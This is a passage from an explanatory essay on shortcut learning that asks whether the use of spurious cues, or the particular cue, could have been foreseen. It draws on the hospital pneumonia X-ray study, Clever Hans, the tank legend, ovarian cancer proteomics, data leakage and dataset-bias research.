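# Foreseeing that classifiers use spurious cues and foreseeing which cue they will use

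## What a shortcut is, and what it means to foresee one

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Developers usually make one by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels on many correctly labeled examples. These classifiers often score well by using a cue that merely accompanies the label in their data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that a neural network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture. They also found that networks trained to detect pneumonia exploited differences between hospitals. Someone who knows the field might well hear about the marker and say, "we knew this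 would happen."

That remark can mean that anyone could have predicted the network would pick up some cue of this sort, or that someone could have predicted the cue would be specifically the hospital or even the marker. Evidence for the broader claim does little to support the narrower one. Hindsight bias, people's tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once they know it, makes it easy to confuse the two.

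### Why a shortcut passes one test and fails another

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data before training, train the classifier on the rest, and then score it on the part they set aside. This is an internal test, because the new examples come from the same source as the training data. It catches overfitting, where a classifier has in effect memorised its training examples and does badly on any others. An external test uses data from a different source, such as another hospital.

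A random split gives both parts of the data the same regularities. If pneumonia cases come mostly from one hospital in the training part, they come mostly from that hospital in the internal test too, and a rule that recognises the hospital scores well on both. At a new hospital that rule no longer helps, while a rule that looks for signs of pneumonia in the lungs would still work. A shortcut is a rule, like the hospital one, that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change in ways that would leave the intended rule working. Zech and colleagues point out that this isn't overfitting, since they measured all their scores on X-rays that the networks had not trained on.

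Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that uses the highway behind the car. If highways and cars are correlated strongly enough in the data, the classifier can score highly in training and on the internal test without using the car at all. How badly it does on new pictures depends on how often the cars in them are on highways.

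External tests are an imperfect way to detect shortcuts, though. Zech and colleagues note that scores can rise or fall at a new site for other reasons, such as how people there chose and labelled the cases. Some shortcuts also still work at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier for collapsed lungs might learn to look for the tube. It could score well at many hospitals and still miss patients who have just arrived and have no tube yet.

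### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) isolated the problem in a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They made 4,000 pictures, half showing a white star and half a white moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger.

At least three rules sort these pictures correctly. A classifier could go by shape, which is what most people would have in mind. It could count white pixels, since stars have more of them. Or it could go by location. An internal test can't distinguish these rules, because all three get every picture right.

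The researchers trained a fully connected network, a simple type in which every pixel has its own connections to the first layer. It reached 100% accuracy in training. Then they tested it on pictures where stars and moons could appear anywhere, and it scored 51.0%, about what guessing would give, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their location.

Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location. Only the researchers preferred shape, so it is misleading to say that the network got the task wrong. This ambiguity extends well beyond toy examples. Alavi (2026) notes in *Peel, Don't Whack* that two causal accounts of the world can produce exactly the same training data but differ on which feature will stay reliable.

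Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four sets, each inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Say star whenever there is a white pixel" belongs here, since every picture has white pixels.
2. Rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit and fail on any new picture.
3. Rules that also pass the internal test. Shape, pixel count and location all get this far.
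4. The intended rule, which keeps working when the test data differ from the training data. Here that is shape.

Shortcuts are the rules that are in the third set but not in the fourth. The third set usually has many members, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They found that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can learn different shortcuts.

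In the same toy experiment, the researchers also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture. It scored 100% both in training and when the shapes moved around, so it hadn't relied on location. But it may not have learned shape, because the test changed only location. The stars were still bigger than the moons, so the network could have told them apart by counting pixels. A test with random sizes would be needed to rule that out.

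In a footnote, Geirhos and colleagues wrote that a convolutional network would be "prevented from taking this shortcut by design". They knew the architecture well, but their prediction about this particular cue, location, is wrong as a general statement. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a small convolutional network to say whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, one class was always near the top of the picture and the other near the bottom. The network scored 99.8% when the test pictures kept that arrangement and 8.4% when the researchers swapped it. A network that had failed to learn the colours would have scored around 50%, so the 8.4% means that this one was following location even when the colours indicated the other class.

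The network could use the edges of the picture to tell where a block was. With the usual border handling, parts of a filter never reach the outermost pixels, so the network can learn filters that respond to a block on one side but not to the same block on the other. When the researchers changed the border handling so that every part of the filter reached every pixel, the network scored 89.7% on both tests. The footnote was right about the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained. Elsewhere in the paper, they say only that convolutions make location harder to use, which is easier to defend.

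### What makes a cue spurious

Researchers use "spurious" loosely. In statistics it describes a correlation that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, surveyed 200 machine-learning papers, 65 of them closely, and found four other meanings. A correlation might count as spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it doesn't hold in new data, because a human wouldn't use it, or because using it does harm.

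All of these objections apply to the X-ray marker, which is part of why it is such a popular example. In other cases, only some of them apply. For example, a diagnostic system that outperforms doctors may well use signs that no doctor uses, and those signs could still be part of the disease. For questions about foresight, the most useful definition is based on relevance. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Failure on new data is then part of the definition of a shortcut. Whether a human would use the cue and whether it does harm are separate questions.

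The drawback is that relevance depends on what someone wants the classifier to do. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that humans, never the data, define the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, give the example of a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The water behind the bird is a spurious cue if the aim is to recognise the bird, but if the aim is to sort birds by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is spurious. Anyone who predicts a spurious cue therefore has to say first what the task is.

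*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a tighter definition, in which a feature is spurious if it adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature gives during training, but adds none once the system is in use. This excludes the stars and moons example, which the looser definition covers. Shape alone determines every label in that example, so location adds no information, yet the network used location.

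Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish spurious correlations from shortcuts, which people often conflate. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only if a model relies on it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained AI agents that could call a search tool, and planted a tag in some of the prompts. When at least 80% of the tagged training prompts were paired with searching, the agents learned to search on maths problems simply because they contained the tag. At 70% and below, this behaviour largely disappeared. The correlation was in the data in both cases, so finding a cue in a dataset is not enough to predict that a model will use it.

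Whether someone can foresee a shortcut also depends on where the correlation comes from. Waterbirds spend more time near water, and Steinmann and colleagues call correlations like this world-induced. They call others sampling-induced, because they come from how people collected the data. Their example is a dataset in which only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Someone who knows about birds could guess the water cue without seeing the dataset, but would have to look at the pictures or know where they came from to guess the signature.

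### Three levels of foresight

Suppose a mushroom club uses its members' photographs to train a classifier to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Before anyone tests it, a sceptic could make a prediction at any of three levels.

- **In kind:** the classifier will use some spurious cue.
- **At the level of a cue family:** it will use something in the mushroom's surroundings. A cue family is a class of cues, such as image backgrounds or marks left by the recording equipment.
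- **In particular:** it will lean towards "edible" when there is a wicker basket in the picture, because members put the mushrooms they plan to eat in baskets.

The prediction in kind is by far the safest, and a theorem supports a version of it. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) prove that if a task has a core feature, one that always matches the right answer, then any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has at least one shortcut feature. This result is weaker than it sounds, because their definition of a feature is so broad that the classifier's own answers, mistakes included, can serve as the shortcut feature. The theorem doesn't help predict which cue a classifier will use, such as baskets.

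To predict a particular cue, the sceptic must record a claim before the result is known, and the claim must name the cue and be one that could turn out wrong. D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar practice for developers, who write down how they expect a model to behave and then run "stress tests" that could prove them wrong. For example, the sceptic could predict that putting poisonous mushrooms in baskets will make the classifier call more of them edible. If the baskets make no difference, the prediction is wrong.

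Testing the basket theory takes a conflict test, in which two cues point to different labels and the classifier has to follow one of them. A drop in accuracy on another club's photographs wouldn't be enough, because it would also fit many other theories, including bad labels. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports a conflict test on robots that act on camera images and a written instruction. The researchers paired the instruction for one task with a visual cue that had always accompanied a different task, then counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the cue. A robot can fail for many reasons, but if it keeps attempting the task that the cue predicts instead of the one in the instruction, the cue is the likely explanation.

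### Twenty candidate cues

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far apart the levels can be. Suppose there are twenty spurious cues the mushroom classifier might use, such as baskets, knives, hands, moss and camera flash. Each has a 10% chance of being used, independently of the others.

The chance that the classifier uses none of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 12%. So the chance that it uses at least one is

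1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

A sceptic who predicts that the classifier will use some spurious cue will be right about 88% of the time, while one who predicts that it will use baskets will be right 10% of the time. If five of the twenty cues belong to the mushroom's surroundings, a prediction that the classifier will use at least one of those five will be right with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

Now suppose the sceptic learns for certain that the classifier uses at least one of the cues. The chance that it uses baskets rises only from 10% to 0.10/0.88, or about 11%, so being certain that the classifier uses some cue barely helps the sceptic predict whether it uses a particular one.

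The length of a list also matters. With the same numbers, a sceptic who lists all twenty cues will probably name a right one, but only because the list includes every cue. On average, two will be hits and eighteen will be misses, so judging the forecast requires counting the misses too.

Real cues are not independent. Alavi analyses the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which suppressing one shortcut makes a model rely more on another. Competition like this can leave the gap just as wide. If the classifier always used exactly one of the twenty cues, each equally likely, the prediction in kind would be certain and each particular prediction would have a 5% chance. If the classifier instead used either all the cues or none, the chance of it using any spurious cue would be only 10%, the same as for baskets, and the gap would disappear.

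The more important assumption is that all the cues are equally likely. If nearly every edible mushroom in the club's photographs is in a basket, and baskets are easy to detect, the probability that the classifier uses baskets might be 90%. A sceptic could then have foreseen the particular cue by looking through the photographs, but not just by reading about shortcuts.

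## What was written before the well-known cases

When the hospital X-ray study appeared in 2018, people had been writing about shortcuts for more than a century. Geirhos and colleagues list "dataset bias", the "tank legend" and the "Clever Hans effect" among the older terms for the problem.

Each of these earlier works should be judged both on how precisely it identified the cue in its own case and on what readers could learn from it about classifiers that nobody had built yet. Works often do better on one than the other, because someone can prove exactly which cue a horse was using without helping anyone predict what a neural network will do with an X-ray.

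### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans to visitors in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he seemed able to add fractions, tell the time and identify the note that spoiled a chord.

Many people suspected that someone was signalling to the horse Clever Hans, but they disagreed about how. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; German original 1907) lists their theories. Critics pointed to the slouch hat and long coat of his owner, von Osten, and to von Osten's hand moving towards a pocket full of carrots. One circus performer blamed von Osten's eyes and another his hands. Others suggested tone of voice, smell, body heat, electricity passing through the ground, and N-rays, a kind of radiation supposedly given off by the brain. Most people who suspected signals thought they were deliberate.

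In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men inspected Hans and reported no tricks and no unintentional signals of any familiar kind. One member, the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then spoke to a newspaper. Its article of 22 September, published before the main experiments, correctly suggested that Hans had learned to pick up cues too faint for people to notice, even von Osten. But the article didn't identify the cue or which of the horse's senses was involved.

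Stumpf made a more specific guess, that the cue was a sound, and he was wrong. In his introduction to the book, he admits that he expected a "nasal whisper", which people can make faintly with their lips closed. He couldn't believe that a horse would see movements that a circus manager on the commission had missed. Yet he already knew that posture could direct a horse, because he had watched a mare called Rosa perform in a Berlin vaudeville and had noticed her exhibitor signalling to her by bending forward.

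Pfungst, who ran the experiments, planned to go through the senses one at a time. He first checked whether Hans needed help, by comparing questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. When Hans read numbers off cards, he got 98% right if the questioner had seen the card and 8% if not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 when the two men repeated the same sums knowing the answers.

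The next tests used large blinders. Hans gave two correct answers in the 35 tests where he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and was right in 89% of the 56 tests where he could. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had given confusing results because Hans kept straining to see round them. A newspaper reported that he could answer perfectly well with blinders on.

Pfungst watched von Osten closely to find out what Hans was looking at. He noticed that von Osten leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it. Pfungst then controlled the movements himself. When he suppressed them, Hans failed, and when he made them on purpose, he could get any number of taps he wanted. These tests are much stronger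 evidence that Hans was responding to the movements than the observation that the movements and the taps went together.

An earlier test had misled people because it kept the cue in place. The zoologist Schillings had shown that Hans could answer strangers when von Osten was away, which persuaded several scientists that the horse could think. Changing the questioner was a bit like testing a classifier at a new hospital, but the strangers made the same movements as von Osten, so the horse's rule still worked.

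After Stumpf published the results in December 1904, some people claimed that they had been right all along. He wasn't impressed, since by then people had put forward "every manner of supposition". With so many guesses, at least one was bound to be close. The critics who suspected signals were right about the general type of cue, but none of the guesses that Pfungst lists was a movement of the head. Someone building a classifier a century later could learn from the case only what kind of failure to expect, not which cue, since an X-ray network has no questioner whose movements it could use.

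### The tank story

The tank story is closer to modern classifiers. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to tell photographs of forests with hidden tanks from those without. The network classifies every photograph correctly, including ones the researchers had held back from training, but then fails on a new batch. Someone notices that all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

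The story of a neural network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to detect sunny weather probably never happened. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back decades and finds no primary source for any of them. The story most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin said he objected that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the picture without them on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim.

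If Fredkin's memory is accurate, he predicted a particular cue. Someone could have tested the prediction by darkening the tank pictures and checking whether the network changed its answers, but there is no evidence that anyone did, and Fredkin doesn't say in his email that his guess was confirmed. He was also recalling something from fifty years earlier, and the story had long been famous by the time he wrote it down.

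Gwern suspects that the talk, which he dates to around 1963, was about the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who were trying to recognise tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford. Their 1964 paper reports no such failure. Kanal wrote in 1991 that the method worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes a picture's overall brightness. If Fredkin was objecting to this system, and it used that step, his guess was probably wrong. If he was objecting to another system, nobody knows whether he was right.

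The story appeared in print in 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told it in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. They called it "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Hubert Dreyfus used almost the same passage in another 1992 book but left out the words "the legend of". Neither version cites a source.

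Since then the cue has kept changing. These are some of the tellings in Gwern's collection:

- **Shadows:** in the 1992 versions, the tank pictures come from a sunny day, and the network learns to tell woods with shadows from woods without them.
- **Clouds:** in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the weather is the other way round, with the tanks under cloudy skies.
- **Time of day:** Blay Whitby's 2012 version has the army on the range in the morning and the photographer back after lunch, so the network goes by the angle of the shadows.
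- **Film development:** the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 2011 that someone had developed two rolls of film differently, which made one set of pictures darker.
- **Picture quality:** a 2002 university lecture contrasts flattering photographs of friendly tanks with blurry spy photographs of enemy ones.

Every version of the story has the same moral, that a network may learn something other than what its trainers intended. People freely change the cue without spoiling the story, so it illustrates a kind of failure and is not evidence about a particular cue. Several versions involve lighting, and a reader might infer a family of cues from them, such as the conditions under which someone took the pictures. Even that is of limited use for modern networks. Gwern points out that developers now routinely standardise the brightness of pictures and vary it at random during training, which makes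 overall brightness a much less useful cue.

Minsky told another story in the same talk that is a better example of spotting a particular cue. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to tell the scores of Bach's chorales from those of chorales by music students. Minsky looked through the pages and saw that the notes in one bottom corner differed, with a single whole note in one set and usually four quarter notes in the other. He suggested that the machine was using the corner, and his friend checked and agreed. Like the first story, this is an old memory with no paper to support it. Minsky identified the cue from the data before anyone had confirmed it, though this isn't quite foresight because he already knew that the machine had succeeded.

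Knowing that classifiers can use spurious cues doesn't seem to protect people from the problem. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described a project in which students photographed insects in alcohol, one species at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well until a heatmap showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich knew the tank story, and called his own error "the oldest mistake in the book". He later advised randomising the order of the photographs, which is sensible when someone can foresee that there may be a spurious cue but not which one.

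### Blood proteins and ovarian cancer

The ovarian cancer case is better documented. In 2002, according to the medical news outlet MDedge, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute led by Emmanuel Petricoin published a method for detecting the disease from blood. A mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, turned each blood sample into a graph of peaks and valleys, and an algorithm looked for a pattern that separated women with cancer from women without it. The early results suggested almost perfect accuracy.

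Researchers used these patterns without identifying the proteins behind them, which made a spurious cue hard to recognise. A metal marker on an X-ray is clearly not part of a lung, but an unidentified peak could be a sign of cancer or an artefact of the machine.

*Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (Baggerly, Morris and Coombes, 2004) compared three experiments by the same research group. Results from one experiment generally did not hold up in the others. For two of them, the way the group had subtracted background signal made the results impossible to reproduce. The calibration that assigns a mass to each peak looked suspect in all three. By the time Baggerly, Coombes and Morris published *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* in 2007, several reports had suggested that much of the apparent pattern could come from experimental bias, meaning differences in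 how the experimenters treated the two sets of samples.

If a laboratory runs most of its cancer samples in one week and most of its healthy samples in the next, any drift in the machine separates the two groups, and the classifier can use the drift. An internal test wouldn't reveal this, because its data would contain the same drift. Running the samples in random order would prevent the problem.

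The original team disputed the criticism. In *Proteomic Pattern Diagnostics*, they noted that one of their datasets had 162 women with ovarian cancer and 91 without, and that they had collected all the blood before clinical workup and surgery. The timing addresses the worry that treatment had changed the patients' blood, but not what happened to the samples after they reached the laboratory.

Keith Baggerly told MDedge that the method might well work, but that "these data sets can't be used to say this approach works." Failing to reproduce a result is also weaker evidence than Pfungst had, because he could turn the cue on and off. The reanalyses do identify a family of cues, the traces of how people handled and measured the samples. This was in print fourteen years before the X-ray study, and a hospital's marker belongs to roughly the same family. A medical researcher who knew the ovarian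 dispute had good reason to check for traces of the equipment or the site, but no reason to expect a metal marker in the corner of the image.

### Leaked information

Entrants in data-mining competitions have a strong incentive to find spurious cues, because any cue that works on the organisers' test data helps them win. The 2008 KDD Cup asked them to identify early breast cancer. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, the winners, Perlich, Melville and colleagues, attribute their success to three main ingredients. They built a fairly simple model using the 117 features the organisers supplied, and adjusted its output to suit the scoring rule. They also used the patient identifier, which turned out to carry information about who had cancer.

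An identifier is a record-keeping label unrelated to breast tissue, so presumably it could predict cancer only because of how someone had put the dataset together. People found this specific cue in medical data before any hospital relied on it. But they found it by examining the dataset, and knowing about it wouldn't help much with a dataset that had no identifiers or assigned them at random.

Two of the winners later helped write *Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, 2011), a general account of the problem. It defines leakage as the introduction of information about the prediction target that should not legitimately be available. Kaufman and colleagues drew on their own industry projects and on controversies in several public competitions. A later version of the paper gives two examples, the INFORMS challenge of 2010 and a social network challenge in 2011.

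This identifies the kind of cue and suggests asking of every input whether the model should have access to it. In a table of data, someone can ask this about each column, and a column of patient identifiers ought to raise suspicion, but an X-ray has no columns to check. The question also has no clear answer for the hospital's marker, which isn't evidence of pneumonia but will still be available to the network in use, because it also appears on new X-rays from the same hospital.

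### Guessing the dataset

Also in 2011, Torralba and Efros showed in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* how to measure how much datasets differ without knowing in advance what the differences are. They took 1,000 pictures from each of twelve popular collections and trained a classifier to identify which collection a picture came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier would do little better than guessing, which would be right 8% of the time. It was right 39% of the time, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as training pictures were added.

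Some of this was harmless, since some collections focus on city streets and others on single objects. So they tried again with only cropped pictures of cars, from five collections. The classifier named the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the differences were visible in the pictures that were easiest to match to a collection. One collection had a strong bias toward side views, another had many racing cars, and in a third, small objects often hid part of the car.

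These differences also affected ordinary classifiers. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find pictures containing cars and scored them by average precision, which rewards ranking pictures with cars above pictures without them. The average score was 53.4% when the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, and 27.5% when they came from the other collections. Some of that gap may not come from shortcuts, because a classifier can also fail on kinds of car it has never seen.

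They proposed four likely sources of the trouble:

- **Selection bias:** a collection favours certain kinds of picture, such as street scenes.
- **Capture bias:** photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways.
- **Label bias:** people disagree about what to call things, such as "grass" or "lawn".
- **Negative set bias:** the pictures without the object are a poor sample of everything else in the world.

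Most of these are close to cue families, and they are about as specific as general advice can get. A reader in 2017 could have asked what each bias on the list would look like in a new dataset. For X-rays from several hospitals, considering either selection or capture bias would have led the reader to differences between the hospitals.

Torralba and Efros also noticed that researchers in their field kept rejecting old datasets as biased and building new ones, which then had much the same biases, "though differently manifested." This amounts to a warning that future datasets would have the same kinds of bias, though the details would vary.

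The warning still held in 2024, when Liu and He repeated the experiment in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with three much larger collections of internet pictures, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A modern network identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even a tiny network with about 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4%.

Liu and He also asked 20 machine-learning researchers to try the task. They could browse labelled training pictures for as long as they liked, and their accuracy averaged 45.4%. They named patterns, such as white backgrounds in DataComp and scenery in YFCC, but these got them only a little above chance. Before hearing the result, nine of those who had worked in computer vision estimated how accurate a network would be. Two said 60%, six said 80% and one said 90%. So most of the nine foresaw that a network would find some reliable difference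 between the collections, even though they couldn't find one themselves.

Researchers still disagree about what the networks are using. Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise and changed the colours, and accuracy mostly stayed between 75% and 81%. They took this as a sign that the networks weren't relying mainly on technical traces such as image compression, but said the exact form of the bias was still largely unclear.

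Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, concluded that much of the bias is in what the pictures show. They replaced each picture with a one-sentence description and trained a classifier on the descriptions, which reached 63.8% accuracy. A classifier trained on outlines of the objects, with no colour or texture, reached 73.2%.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute networks' ability to tell image collections apart to resizing. The collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and resizing them all to one size leaves faint traces. When the researchers gave a trained network 1,000 meaningless textures, all of a small size common in DataComp, it assigned 808 of them to DataComp. When they changed the resizing so that every picture was first shrunk to a smaller size and then enlarged, accuracy fell from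 84.21% to 70.91%.

The two findings are compatible. The descriptions and outlines show that differences in content exist and that a classifier can learn them, but not that a network trained on ordinary photographs uses them. The textures show that such a network can use cues other than content, since they had no content. But 70.91% is still more than twice the accuracy expected from guessing, so resizing traces are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The extra resizing also destroys some genuine detail, which could account for part of the drop.

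The networks probably use both, but nobody has settled in what proportions, even in hindsight and with public datasets and networks that anyone can retrain. Predicting the cue beforehand would have been even harder.

The table below gives both grades for each work.

| Work | Date | Level in its own case | Level for later classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of Clever Hans | 1904 | Cue family | Kind |
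| Pfungst | 1907 | Particular, by experiment | Kind |
| Fredkin's objection | About 1963 | Particular, unconfirmed | Cue family at most |
| Kanal and Randall | 1964 | None | None |
| The tank story in print | 1992 | Particular, but the cue varies | Kind |
| Baggerly and colleagues | 2004 | Cue family | Cue family |
| Perlich and colleagues | 2008 | Particular, from the data | Kind |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 2011 | Particular, in competitions | Kind |
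| Torralba and Efros | 2011 | Cue families | Cue families |
| Liu and He | 2024 | Kind | Kind |

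## The hospital X-ray study

In the hospital X-ray study, Zech and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that detects pneumonia would still work at a hospital it hadn't trained on. Retellings tend to centre on the metal marker, which the team didn't set out to study. Other researchers had published CheXNet, a convolutional network for chest X-rays, in 2017 and reported its performance on an internal test. Zech and colleagues rebuilt it and tested it across three hospital systems.

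### The joint network

They used 158,323 chest X-rays, and the share labelled as pneumonia varied enormously between the three sources.

| Source | X-rays | Patients | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

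Part of this difference was real. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff take to patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. But Mount Sinai's labels also used a looser standard than those at the other two sites. The program that processed its radiology reports counted a case as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

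The researchers trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, and used the Indiana data only for testing. They scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana test |
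|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The researchers compared five pairs of internal and external test scores, and the external score was significantly lower in three. The NIH network did worse at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network did worse at NIH, and the joint network did worse at Indiana. The two single-hospital networks also scored lower at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so those drops could easily be due to chance.

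The joint network scored an AUC of 0.931 on the two hospitals together, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on them separately, with the same X-rays and the same outputs. The scores differ because the AUC compares different pairs of patients in each case. Within one hospital, both patients in every pair come from the same place, so recognising the hospital is useless. Combining the hospitals adds pairs with one Mount Sinai patient and one NIH patient, and the hospital is a very good clue for comparing those.

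To find out how good, the researchers ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one without using the pictures at all. This scored 0.861. The number is easy to reproduce approximately. Going by the overall pneumonia rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. If someone picks one of each at random, the ranking is right when the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, which has probability 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.736. Both come from the same hospital with probability 0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80 = 0.248. Those pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is

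0.736 + 0.248/2 = 0.86.

A network could do better by ranking the hospitals this way and using the lungs to break the ties. If it broke them as well as the joint network did within each hospital, it would score

0.736 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.064 × 0.733 ≈ 0.93,

which is almost exactly what the joint network scored. The match is suggestive, but it isn't proof that the network worked this way. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.862 on the combined test without training on a single NIH picture, so it never had the chance to learn that pneumonia was rarer at NIH. Some of the comparisons between hospitals were probably easy for other reasons, perhaps because Mount Sinai's patients were more obviously ill.

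### Changing the pneumonia rates

Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by varying how well the hospital predicted the diagnosis. They built five groups of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. They trained a new network on each group, then tested it on patients from Indiana and on new patients from the same two hospitals, with the cases divided the same way as in training.

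The "hospital alone" column below gives the score that a network would get on each group if it predicted from the hospital alone, calculated as in the previous section.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
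| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the hospital was useless as a cue, and the network did about equally well internally and at Indiana. As the gap between the rates widened in either direction, the network's internal score rose. Its score at Indiana didn't, because every Indiana X-ray comes from the same place, and recognising that place can't help rank one patient above another.

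The Indiana scores fell from 0.732 in the balanced group to 0.641 in the group most skewed towards Mount Sinai. A network that can often predict pneumonia from the hospital may learn less about lungs, which would explain the fall. But the Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730), so the fall is less certain than the rise in the internal scores.

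This experiment is much better evidence than the original drop at Indiana. Differences in labelling or in how ill the patients were could explain a drop at a new hospital, but they can't easily explain a pattern that appears when only the pneumonia rates change. The experiment doesn't show how the network recognised the hospital, because skewing the rates makes every sign of the hospital more useful at once, including the marker, the scanner and the hospital's image compression.

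Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found the same problem in a larger set of comparisons. They trained networks on one of four public chest X-ray datasets, then added a second, and tested on both. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital. In 47 of 108 comparisons, the extra data lowered accuracy in whichever of these four groups the network classified least accurately, even though the data came from a hospital in the test.

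They then tested whether the hospital was the cause by separating patients for whom guessing from the hospital would give the right diagnosis, such as a patient with pneumonia at the hospital where it was more common, from those for whom it would give the wrong one. In 37 of the 47 cases, adding the second dataset raised accuracy for the first set of patients and lowered it for the second. This is close to a conflict test, since the hospital and the disease point to different labels for the second set. Equalising the disease rates between the datasets improved the worst group's accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases, which is also consistent with the hospital being the cause.

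### What the researchers knew at each stage

The order in which Zech and colleagues learned these things matters for anyone who says that the result was foreseeable.

The researchers suspected from the start that networks might do worse at new hospitals. In their introduction, they warn that this is especially likely if the internal data contains confounding variables (outside factors linked to the disease) that the external data lacks. They roughly predicted the kind of failure, but didn't say which confounding variables to expect.

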